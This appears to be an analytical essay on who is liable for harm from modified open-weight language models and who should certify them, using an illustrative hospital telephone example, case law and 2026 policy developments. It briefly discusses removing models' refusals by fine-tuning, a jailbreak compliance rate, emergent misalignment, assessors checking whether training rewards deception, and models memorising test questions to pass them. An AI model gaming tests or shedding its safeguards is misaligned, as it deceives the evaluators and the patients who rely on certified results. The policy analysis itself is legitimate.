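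A laboratory also risks liability when its name appears on a modified model. A company that authorises others to put its name on a product can count as the product's manufacturer. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the 1985 version of this rule broadly in a case about a coffee machine that carried Philips's trade mark but was made by a subsidiary. Meta's naming rule for Llama derivatives might make Meta count as their manufacturer, though Meta could reply that the name only describes the model's origin.

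If several parties are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. No contract term or national cap may reduce what they owe her, so an "as is" clause in a model licence does not affect her claim. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence and presume a defect if a defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without explaining how the model works.

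Negligence claims lack these advantages. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, then withdrew it. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the idea.

### How US courts treat altered products

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so results vary. Many states recognise a substantial-change defence, which protects a manufacturer if somebody alters the product after sale and the alteration causes the injury. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine injured a young worker's hand. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer had known what the factory was doing. If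 somebody removes a model's refusals, the laboratory that developed the model could make a similar argument.

The same court later limited the defence. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it allowed a claim over a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to be removable. Either side could cite *Lopez* in a case about open weights, because a laboratory publishes weights so that people can change them but usually does not intend people to remove the safety training. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the court held that a manufacturer protected from a design claim may still have to warn users about the danger of such a change.

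Other courts ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the modification. New Jersey's highest court held in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984) that a manufacturer could be liable for a machine that the owner had altered, if the alteration was foreseeable and the original design helped cause the injury. Hacker and Holweg cite an Ohio case, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan* (1995), where the court accepted that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect. Fine-tuning is clearly foreseeable, and researchers have warned since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The patient would still need to show that the laboratory could reasonably have designed the model differently.

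The component-parts doctrine generally protects a supplier whose part was sound, unless the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into a defective product. DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, which used it in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996 in the *TMJ Implants* litigation. The laboratory has a weaker case than DuPont if its own safety training included bad advice about chest pain, and a stronger one if the model learned to delay urgent callers only from the firm's transcripts.

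Under the apparent-manufacturer doctrine, a company that presents another's product as its own can be liable as if it were the manufacturer. Indiana's highest court considered how this applies to trade mark licences in *Kennedy v. Guess* (2004), after an umbrella carrying the Guess name injured a man's eye. It held that a licensor's liability should reflect its role in designing, making, advertising or distributing the product. Under that approach, a laboratory that only required modifiers to mention its model's name would probably bear a small share of the liability or none.

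Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, so the volunteer would face a negligence claim at most. The same is true of the hospital in most states, because courts usually treat hospitals as service providers.

### New US statutes and AI cases

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the firm nor the hospital could therefore use that defense in California. They could still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault, so the statute does not settle how they should divide the damages.

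The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and treat a deployer who substantially modifies a system as a developer. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. Both bills went to Senate committees and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

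In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early chatbot case, a mother sued after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of the Character.AI app to proceed. The judge also let her pursue claims against Google as the alleged maker of the underlying language model, a component of the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

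Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act after learning of them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to companies that make or modify language models. After a report of harm, the laboratory could at least publish a warning and correct its own file.

None of these decisions settles whether the developer of an open-weight model is liable for harm caused by a version modified by someone it has never heard of. The companies in *Garcia*, by contrast, had allegedly worked closely together.

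### When a certifier owes a duty to a patient

Suppose a university group had tested the volunteer's exact file and wrongly certified it for urgent calls. The Directive's list of liable parties does not include certifiers, so the patient would have to bring a claim under national law. She has no contract with the group and has probably never seen its certificate.

In the best-known European example, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was the notified body that assessed PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, it visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice, but never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP went into liquidation in 2010, and many women sued TÜV Rheinland, which maintained that PIP had deceived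 it too.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 in Germany, and the German court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2017, the Court of Justice held in case C-219/15 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might not comply. It accepted that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

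Schmitt lost in Germany because she had not shown a breach of duty. In another PIP case in 2020, Germany's highest civil court accepted that a notified body could be liable to patients for breaching medical device rules. A Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Whether a patient could recover damages from the same certifier depended on her country, her evidence and when her case was decided. The university group's liability would be even less certain, because no statute governs voluntary certificates of model safety.

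In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a leading American case, Zayda Hanberry slipped on a vinyl floor in shoes she had bought after seeing the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal. A California appeals court held that she could sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because it had lent its reputation to the sale and might not have examined the shoes properly. The court refused to make the publisher strictly liable, as if it had made or sold the shoes. A court that follows *Hanberry* would hold a certifier liable for careless testing, but not for every fault it missed.

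Unlike Hanberry, the patient did not personally rely on the certification, but US courts often apply a broader rule from section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law. Under this rule, someone who carelessly does work that they should recognise as necessary to protect others can be liable for physical harm if either the injured person or the client relied on that work. The patient may therefore have a claim if the hospital commissioned the certificate and put the copy into service because of it. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court held that a body that set standards for blood banks and accredited them owed a duty to a man who had caught HIV from a transfusion.

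The fingerprint on a certificate also limits the certifier's exposure to liability. If the group had certified only the firm's 16-bit version, it could fairly argue that the hospital ran a different file.

### Disclaimers, caps and insurance

A certifier can ask its client to accept a limit on liability, but the patient has not signed that contract. The Directive's ban on liability caps would not help her because it covers only the parties the Directive makes liable, so her position would again depend on national law. A certifier can more safely limit what it promises, for example by stating that nobody tested the model against deliberate attacks.

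Limits on liability also affect how much testing is worth paying for. In an invented example, another €60,000 of tests would reduce the chance of wrongly certifying a harmful model from 3 to 1 per cent, and each such mistake would cause €5 million of harm.

| Certifier's position | Expected saving from the extra tests | Do the tests pay for themselves? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liable for the full €5 million | €100,000 | Yes |
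| Liability capped at €1 million | €20,000 | No |
| Fully insured at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured, with an €80,000 discount for running the tests | €80,000 | Yes |

These sums leave out reputation, which may matter more to a university than to a company with few other clients. They also assume the certifier can pay. If the group has only €1 million, full liability gives it the same incentive as the cap, and the patient may get only a fraction of her loss. Insurance makes a certificate worth more to her, but it encourages careful testing only if the insurer checks the tests or adjusts the premium. The AI Act generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance.

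The wording of an insurance policy can also leave victims without cover. PIP's insurer covered only harm in France, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the EU treaty's ban on nationality discrimination did not apply to that limit. Unlimited liability, however, might lead a cautious certifier to refuse models for urgent calls and examine only harmless ones.

### Whether responsibility should follow control

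Buytaert argues in *Responsibility follows control* that liability for harm should fall on those who controlled the choices that led to it. Several parties can share responsibility for one incident because each had a different chance to prevent it. He compares this with drink-driving, where the driver is responsible but many US states also let victims sue a bar that served someone visibly drunk.

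In the hospital example, the laboratory would be liable for what it trained and tested, the firm for its transcripts, and the hospital for connecting an untested file to its telephone line without a rule that transfers urgent callers to a nurse. This gives each party a reason to take the precautions that only it can take, and avoids making the laboratory liable for uses it cannot see.

Control is harder to assign when a fault comes from the base model but appears only after fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg would compare the two models. If the base model does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the modifier would be liable. If it does, the original provider would be liable, and the modifier could be too if both contributed. Suppose testers replay the patient's call 1,000 times on each model. The base model gives bad advice 20 times and the firm's version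 200 times. If fine-tuning only added failures, it accounts for (200 − 20) / 200, or 90 per cent, of the bad answers from the firm's version. With open weights, testers can run this comparison years later, as long as someone has kept both models' files and the settings.

Statistical significance is a poor dividing line, however, because a single bad answer already proves that the base can fail. A court would instead need to decide what failure rate is acceptable. The comparison can also miss a weakness in the base. If emergent misalignment depends on a persona already present in the base, the base might still pass all 1,000 replays, and the firm would take all the blame. A fairer investigation would fine-tune several comparable base models on the same transcripts, using several random seeds for each. If only the laboratory's model regularly went wrong, that would be evidence of a fault in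 the base.

Whether such a weakness is a legal defect is untested. The Directive takes foreseeable use into account, and people publish open weights partly so that others can fine-tune them. The laboratory could not easily claim that the problem was undiscoverable, because researchers have described it publicly. But it might not know how to prevent the problem, and holding it liable for every unlucky training run would be harsh. The case for liability is stronger if the laboratory knew of a weakness and failed to warn modifiers, because it controls what it tells them.

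The control principle also does little for a patient when the person most at fault is anonymous or has no money. If the volunteer's careless quantization caused the bad advice, the patient may never find the volunteer, and a judgment against a hobbyist might not cover a month of her care. PIP's bankruptcy similarly left its victims to pursue the certifier and the insurer. Joint liability passes the missing share to whichever liable party can pay. The Directive also lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably ones not publicly funded, for victims who cannot recover from anyone.

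Making the hospital pay is still consistent with the control principle, because the hospital chose a file whose maker it could not identify. It could have run the firm's version or bought a system from an insured company. The principle offers less support for making the laboratory pay merely because it is rich, and doing so would give the firm less reason to take care.

Supporters of open-source development reply that liability would end free release. Someone who gives a model away earns nothing from uses they never see, so they cannot set money aside for damages if one causes harm. A company that sells access to a closed model can raise its price, refuse risky customers or correct the model on its own servers. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can burden small developers disproportionately, and lawsuits could do the same.

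The history of medical implants partly supports this fear. DuPont won its appeal, but it and other suppliers restricted sales of implant materials because of the cost of lawsuits. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to protect these suppliers. A supplier can therefore stop selling a useful product even if it expects to win in court.

This is a good argument against strict liability for volunteers, which neither the Directive nor US law generally imposes. It is weaker for a large company that releases weights to attract customers to its paid services, because the company profits from the release and can buy insurance. It does not justify excusing a business that sells a telephone system containing a free model. Protecting the volunteer leaves the hospital with the risk of using the copy, and a small clinic may be unable to test the file or pay for an injury. Such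 a clinic would do better to buy from a supplier that accepts liability and so has a reason to pay for the test calls.

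## Proposals for who should certify derivatives

Liability gives a supplier a reason to test its model, but a hospital that wants to use the model on a telephone line still has to decide whose certificate to accept. The certifier could be the base developer, the modifier, an independent auditor, a licensed private verifier, a public body, a host or the community of users. Another option is to certify only the systems that organisations put to use, not the models themselves.

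### The base developer

The argument for the base developer has three premises:

1. It knows more than anyone else about how the base model came to behave as it does.
2. It already has the tests, the computing power and the staff.
3. It can apply the same tests to every derivative of its model, so buyers can compare the results.

A laboratory could publish a test suite with its base model and let modifiers advertise the laboratory's approval if their derivatives pass. Google does something similar with its Android operating system. Anyone may change Android's open-source code, but a manufacturer that wants to install Google's apps must first pass Google's compatibility tests. The tests are public, and manufacturers run them on their own devices.

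Android also shows the main danger. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because Google barred manufacturers that wanted its apps from selling any phone running a version of Android it had not approved. A laboratory that sold its own software to clinics would have a similar motive to fail the firm's version, or to approve only modifiers that avoided rival base models.

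The laboratory could reduce this danger by publishing its pass marks and letting an outsider hear appeals. But if anyone can run the tests and check the result, buyers have less need for the laboratory's certification. The laboratory also can't infer from its knowledge of the base model what the derivative learned from the firm's transcripts.

Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will need to make base developers reduce the risks from later modification, for example by adding safeguards and limiting some kinds of change, but they would not make these developers certifiers. They acknowledge that developers may become too restrictive and that a regulator may have no direct way to intervene when the safeguards fail. With open weights, a developer can write limits into the licence but cannot stop anyone from retraining a downloaded file.

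They therefore also propose that governments monitor modifiers and be ready to regulate those who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Such a modifier might have to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. These duties would probably not apply to the firm's appointment model, so they would not produce the evidence the hospital needs.

### The modifier

The firm that modifies a model knows which transcripts it used, and it can test a new version before anyone downloads it. Every derivative has a modifier, so the number of potential testers grows with the number of derivatives. This makes a declaration by the modifier the cheapest option.

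In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission accepts declarations of this kind for many electronic products. The supplier tests a product for radio interference, keeps the records and names a US-based responsible party, which must give the Commission the records on request. If someone else modifies the product without that party's authorisation, the modifier becomes the responsible party.

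A scheme for models could go further and require the firm to publish its file's fingerprint, test calls, answers and pass mark. Anyone could challenge the result, and if the firm did not answer a challenge within 30 days, it would have to remove the claim.

The firm has an interest in a favourable result. Suppose a false label earns it an extra €50,000, and one false label in ten is successfully challenged. The penalty must then exceed €500,000 for the firm to expect a loss from lying. If public records raised the share successfully challenged to one in two, a penalty above €100,000 would be enough.

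An anonymous volunteer could escape a penalty of that size by abandoning the account and opening another. Someone must also judge the challenges. A declaration is therefore reasonable for a model that suggests recipes, or as the first document in an application for certification, but the hospital should not rely on one alone for urgent calls.

### Independent auditors

Someone who profits from a model should not decide whether there is enough evidence that it is safe, and most buyers lack the skill to judge this themselves. An independent expert could judge it for them.

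Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for frontier companies, those whose AI is no more than a year behind the best. The last column of the table applies the same idea to the firm's version.

| Level | What the audit involves | Feasible now? | Possible equivalent for the firm's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
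| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on the company's information, mainly about one system | Yes, at the peak of current practice | Test calls on the exact file, plus the firm's account of its training |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a wider look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The transcripts and records of failed training runs as well |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across the company's systems and processes | No | Proof of which transcripts the firm used |
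| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | No | Proof that the firm concealed no other data or training runs |

A university group could do the AAL-1 test on any derivative it can download, without permission. The rest of Brundage and colleagues' plan suits small derivatives badly. They want auditors to examine a company's decisions, security and internal use of AI, because testing one model in isolation can mislead. A volunteer who makes a derivative has no staff to interview and no board records to read. Theft of the weights, one of the risks they want auditors to cover, does not matter for a file that anyone may download.

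Other parts of the plan would work at any size. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their findings, which would lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer held. Standard terms would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. Such a body could repeat a sample of tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

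Evaluators and their critics disagree about how independent the evaluators are. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, frontier companies may not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and the evaluators' pay may not depend on their findings.

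Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's longer standard, AEF-1, cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage over an evaluator. He also argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics object to some evaluators' close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

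Evaluators of open-weight models have less reason to fear losing future access. A university group that publishes a harsh report on a firm's model can still download the next version. It would lose only material that the firm shares voluntarily, such as transcripts. Job offers and donors' investments could still influence the group as much as they could an evaluator of closed models.

### OpenAI's principles for outside assessors

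*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's account, published on 22 September 2026, of how outside assessment should work. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence. OpenAI says the claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. "Safety aligned" does not meet this definition, but the minimum claim for the hospital's copy nearly does.

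A safety case combines claims into an argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence is sound, whether its teams kept to the conditions of the case, and whether its training methods reward deception. Assessors would also test whether safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Under OpenAI's seven principles, a company would get time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, and it could request redactions.

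The delay makes sense for a model on OpenAI's servers, because the company can correct it for every user at once. But if testers find that the volunteer's copy sends urgent callers away, correcting it produces a new file while the hospital keeps running the old one, so the hospital should hear about the problem immediately. A delay is easier to defend when the finding is a method of attack that publication would spread.

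In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of this work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible and the work valuable, but argues that it falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than that pledge. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns more broadly that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

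A firm that publishes a modified model's weights cannot restrict access to them in this way, but it could still promise a certifier its training records and then hand over only some of them.

### What the White House accord covers

President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

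- internal controls on the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

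The accord covers almost no derivatives. Neither the firm nor the volunteer has signed it, and neither have Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose base models have many derivatives. Some signatories release open-weight models, and the controls might cover such a model before release if it counted as a frontier model. They might also cover any frontier derivative the signatory made itself, but they would not cover versions made by others.

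Even when a company has signed, the auditor examines whether its controls work and does not certify a particular file. If the laboratory in the hospital example had signed, a good audit would give the hospital more reason to believe the laboratory's report on the base model, but no evidence about the 4-bit copy's answers to callers.

### Licensed private verifiers

Licensing private testers is an attempt to combine a government's public mandate to set goals with the testers' technical staff, which governments often lack. In *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, Fathom argues for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). A government would set safety goals and authorise several IVOs, which would work out how to measure whether a product meets those goals. AI companies could then voluntarily seek certification as a sign that they had met a heightened standard of care.

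California adopted a much reduced form of this idea in SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set out by 1 January 2028 how verifiers can apply, what criteria they must meet and how the agency can suspend or remove them. Nobody has to hire a verifier. The agency must also state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI model.

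A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters, unregistered people may not sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from that date. Both laws define this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A university group that only tested a derivative with 3,000 calls would probably not be conducting such an audit, so it could keep testing without registering.

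Legislators weakened the legal protection that certification would give developers. Under an early version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified at the time of the injury. The injured person could have rebutted that presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from developing, modifying or using AI.

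The enacted version is fairer to the patient. She has little access to the firm's records, so a presumption in the firm's favour could defeat a good claim. The firm can still offer its audit as evidence, and she can reply that the auditor never tested urgent calls. But a modifier gains less from verification under this version and may decide not to pay for it.

Other states have gone in different directions:

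- Illinois now requires frontier developers to have independent audits every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.
- Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme for verifiers, Fathom announced.
- Virginia asked a legislative commission to study the idea. If the commission favoured a framework, it was also to assess whether licensing was feasible, and its report was due by 1 November 2026, according to the Virginia Legislative Information System.
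- An Ohio bill would restore the presumption that California dropped. A witness described it at a hearing that Citizen Portal summarised, and expected schools and buyers of health care to be among the first to look for a verifier's mark.

That witness had buyers like the hospital in mind. But the Illinois audits do not cover a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, and the California scheme has no criteria yet.

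Competition between verifiers could weaken the standard because the most lenient may get the most work, as happened with pollution auditors in Gujarat. California forbids payment that depends on the result and lets the agency remove a verifier with a conflict of interest. But a client may still choose and pay its verifier, and the verifier may hope for repeat business. The law's independence test covers operational and management dependence on the client, whereas the EU's Code of Practice also rules out financial dependence. Having an agency assign verifiers at random would do more to remove the temptation to be lenient.

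The software industry objected for other reasons. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance (BSA) feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. In its letter on the bill, BSA argued that companies' own impact assessments and risk management could ensure responsible AI without the problems of third-party audits. It welcomed amendments in August that removed a planned state commission and state-written safety standards. The enacted law partly addresses the concern about duplication, because the agency must accept existing audits where practicable. Internal assessments do not address the case for an outside check, because they leave the decision with the seller.

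OpenAI supported both Californian laws. *The AI policy window is open*, by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026), also called for mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities. Such rules could in principle cover a powerful derivative regardless of who made it, though few modifiers could afford to show that their model fell below the capability threshold.

### Public bodies

A public agency has no model to sell, can sometimes compel companies to hand over information, and may be able to order a dangerous product off the market. No private certifier has all of these advantages. The EU, the United States and China have each given public bodies some role in testing models, but none of the three certifies derivatives as safe.

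Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information. These powers apply to providers wherever they are based, but a firm that modifies a model usually does not become its provider unless the modification crosses the one-third compute threshold. The AI Office could therefore investigate the laboratory that developed the original model much more easily than the firm that modified it. A modified model is not certified just because the AI Office has not investigated it.

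The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested open-weight models and published the results. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. An agency can test an open-weight model this way without the developer's cooperation, so the center could do the same for a popular derivative.

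Under a newer American programme, developers can voluntarily give the government a state-of-the-art model for up to 30 days before release. People familiar with the process told Fortune (2026) that the programme does not include open-weight models. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that it should, because their everyday use carries the same kinds of risk as that of closed models.

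MacCarthy considers the objection that testing is pointless because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards within minutes. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison is weak, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can refuse a customer. A better reply is that worst-case tests of capability, like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, are still informative after someone removes the model's refusals.

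China reviews services more than model files. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical document, since followed by a national standard, companies building on someone else's base model were to use one that had itself been filed. An application that directly uses a filed model can register locally through a simpler process. Later products therefore benefit somewhat from the base model's review, but the state still handles each service separately.

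The 2024 document set a pass mark of 90 per cent on a sample of at least 1,000 questions. A service could fail one question in ten and still pass, while the minimum claim for the hospital's copy allows one failure in 1,000 urgent calls. The Chinese test also covers political content, so a buyer elsewhere would need to know how the service scored on each part.

Public review on this scale could not cover all derivatives. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed China's national filing. About that many new Qwen derivatives now appear every day and a half. An agency could concentrate on base models, the most popular derivatives and a random sample of other certifiers' work, but the volunteer's copy would then go untested unless it was popular or came up in the sample.

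### The host

Most users get their models from a few hosting platforms, so one platform's decision can affect everyone who downloads a file there. A platform can compare file fingerprints, show a certificate beside the matching file and remove the certificate when it lapses. It can do this for millions of models at little extra cost.

Hugging Face already lets publishers require users to accept terms or share contact details before downloading a model. In 2022, Hugging Face itself blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on posts from an abusive internet forum, but copies remained available elsewhere.

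MacCarthy thinks governments could restrict dangerous open-weight models by acting against hosts and cloud companies. That would make such models harder for ordinary businesses to get, although it would not erase private copies. A visible warning might be enough for the hospital, which has no reason to search the internet for a model that the main host has withdrawn for mishandling emergencies.

A host that certified models itself would have a conflict of interest if it also sold or promoted them, because it would gain from a lenient standard. After Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, that host's owner would also have its own models to favour. A host can avoid much of this conflict by following published rules for displaying certificates that others issue, and by letting publishers appeal.

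The host could also stop badges from passing to new files. Whenever someone uploads weights with a different fingerprint, the site would show "no certificate for this file", even if the page named a certified parent. The volunteer's description could still say "safety aligned", but a warning would appear beside those words.

### The community of users

When a model's weights and the test are both open, people can check a result themselves without relying on a certifier. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard did something similar for general ability, running more than 13,000 models, many of them derivatives, through the same public tests before it closed in 2025. A safety leaderboard could publish each model's answers as well as its scores, so that anyone could dispute how the judge marked them.

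People who modify a model can train it on public test questions, and a model that has memorised the test may fail when a real user words things differently. A test organiser can make memorisation harder by keeping a new set of questions secret, publishing a cryptographic hash of them before testing, and releasing the questions afterwards. Others can then check that the organiser did not swap the questions, but the next round will need new ones.

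Anyone can rerun an open test, but perhaps nobody will. If each person who downloads a model has a chance r of repeating the test, the chance that none of n people does so is

(1 − r)^n

If one in every 1,000 downloaders repeated the test, a model with 10,000 downloads would almost certainly get at least one check. A model with 200 downloads would have an 82 per cent chance of getting none, and over 85 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads.

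Funding could fill some of these gaps, for example through small payments for each confirmed error or public support like that planned for open-source attestations, but it would not make anyone accountable for the results. If forty strangers rerun a test and all miss the same problem, a patient harmed by it has no certifier to sue. Community tests are therefore most useful as a check on a certificate signed by an identifiable organisation.

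### Certifying only the deployed system

All the proposals so far assume that someone should certify a model. The case against this is that people use a model as part of a larger system, and the rest of the system also affects safety. A poor model that answers telephone calls might be safe enough if the system sends every caller who mentions a symptom to a nurse, and the wrong tools might make even a good model dangerous. On this view, a certifier should examine the whole system and leave the model itself uncertified.

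UL's approval of complete appliances, the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems and China's filing of services work roughly this way. The approach also gives the certifier a client that can be identified and located, and that usually has insurance. The volunteer could stay anonymous, and the hospital would have to find out which model it was running.

Testing each system separately could waste a lot of money, however. In the earlier example, 40 hospitals run the same file, which costs €60,000 to test. If testing each hospital's own instructions and tools costs another €10,000, the total is €2.8 million when every hospital pays for both tests, but €460,000 when they share the test of the file. Certifiers can get this saving without certifying the model in general by reusing test results for the exact file, as UL does for recognised components.

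System certificates also don't cover people who use a model privately to cause harm, because those people will never apply for one. Certifying the derivative would do little to stop them either, since they can retrain it or choose an uncensored version. Testing the base model for dangerous capabilities before its release is more relevant to that risk.

For the hospital, certifying the system is the strongest of the eight proposals, provided the certifier gets good evidence about the model file it uses. A separate certificate for the model is most useful when many buyers run the same file for a similar purpose.

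### Comparing the candidates

The table compares the candidates for certifying derivatives. "Access" refers to information other than the weights, since every candidate can download those. An asterisk marks a judgement open to dispute.

| Candidate | Access | Independence | Knowledge of the change | Capacity for volume | Power to withdraw | Answerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
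| Base developer | Its own records | Low* | Low | Medium | Its approval | High |
| Modifier | Its own records | Low | High* | High | Its claim and upload | Varies* |
| Independent auditor | By agreement | Medium* | Medium | Low | Its certificate | Medium |
| Licensed verifier | By agreement | Medium* | Medium | Low | Its certificate | Medium* |
| Public body | By law, from some companies* | High* | Medium | Low | Sometimes the model itself | Low* |
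| Host | Upload records | Low* | Low | High* | Label and download | Low |
| Community | None | Mixed* | Low | Uneven | None | Low |
| Certifier of the system only | By agreement | Medium | Low* | Low* | Its certificate | High* |

The base developer rates low on independence, even if it has never met the modifier, because it gains when its family of models looks safe and may compete with the modifier. The host rates low mainly because of Nvidia's planned purchase. A non-profit host with no models of its own would rate higher.

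Auditors and licensed verifiers get the same rating for independence because a licence does not change who chooses and pays them. Assigning them at random would raise both ratings. A public body has nothing to sell, but it may favour domestic companies or the government's political views, so its "high" rating refers only to commercial independence. Community testers may include the modifier's friends and rivals under invented names, and an outsider cannot easily tell how many.

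Modifiers know what changes they made to a model, but often do not know how those changes affected its behaviour. The makers of Sushi-Coder, for example, may not have known that its safety score had dropped. A public body's access depends on the law, and the AI Office can exercise its powers over the laboratory more easily than over the firm.

A host can check many derivatives using fingerprints, labels and automated tests, but if someone had to read the models' answers, it could check no more than an auditor can. The certifier of a system starts with little knowledge of how anyone changed the weights, though a buyer with enough purchasing power could make the supplier disclose this. Each certifier can check only a few systems, but there are far fewer hospital telephone systems than derivatives, so the total work might be manageable.

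Modifiers range from the volunteer, who is barely answerable, to an insured company, which is substantially so. A licensed verifier can be sued and lose its licence, but if it has little money, neither will pay for the patient's care. Public bodies answer to courts and legislatures, yet in many countries an injured person finds it hard to win damages for a regulator's mistake. Whether answerability is "high" when a system is certified depends on the contract. The hospital or its supplier is usually easy to identify and sue, but the certifier's own answerability depends on its insurance and the law on negligence.
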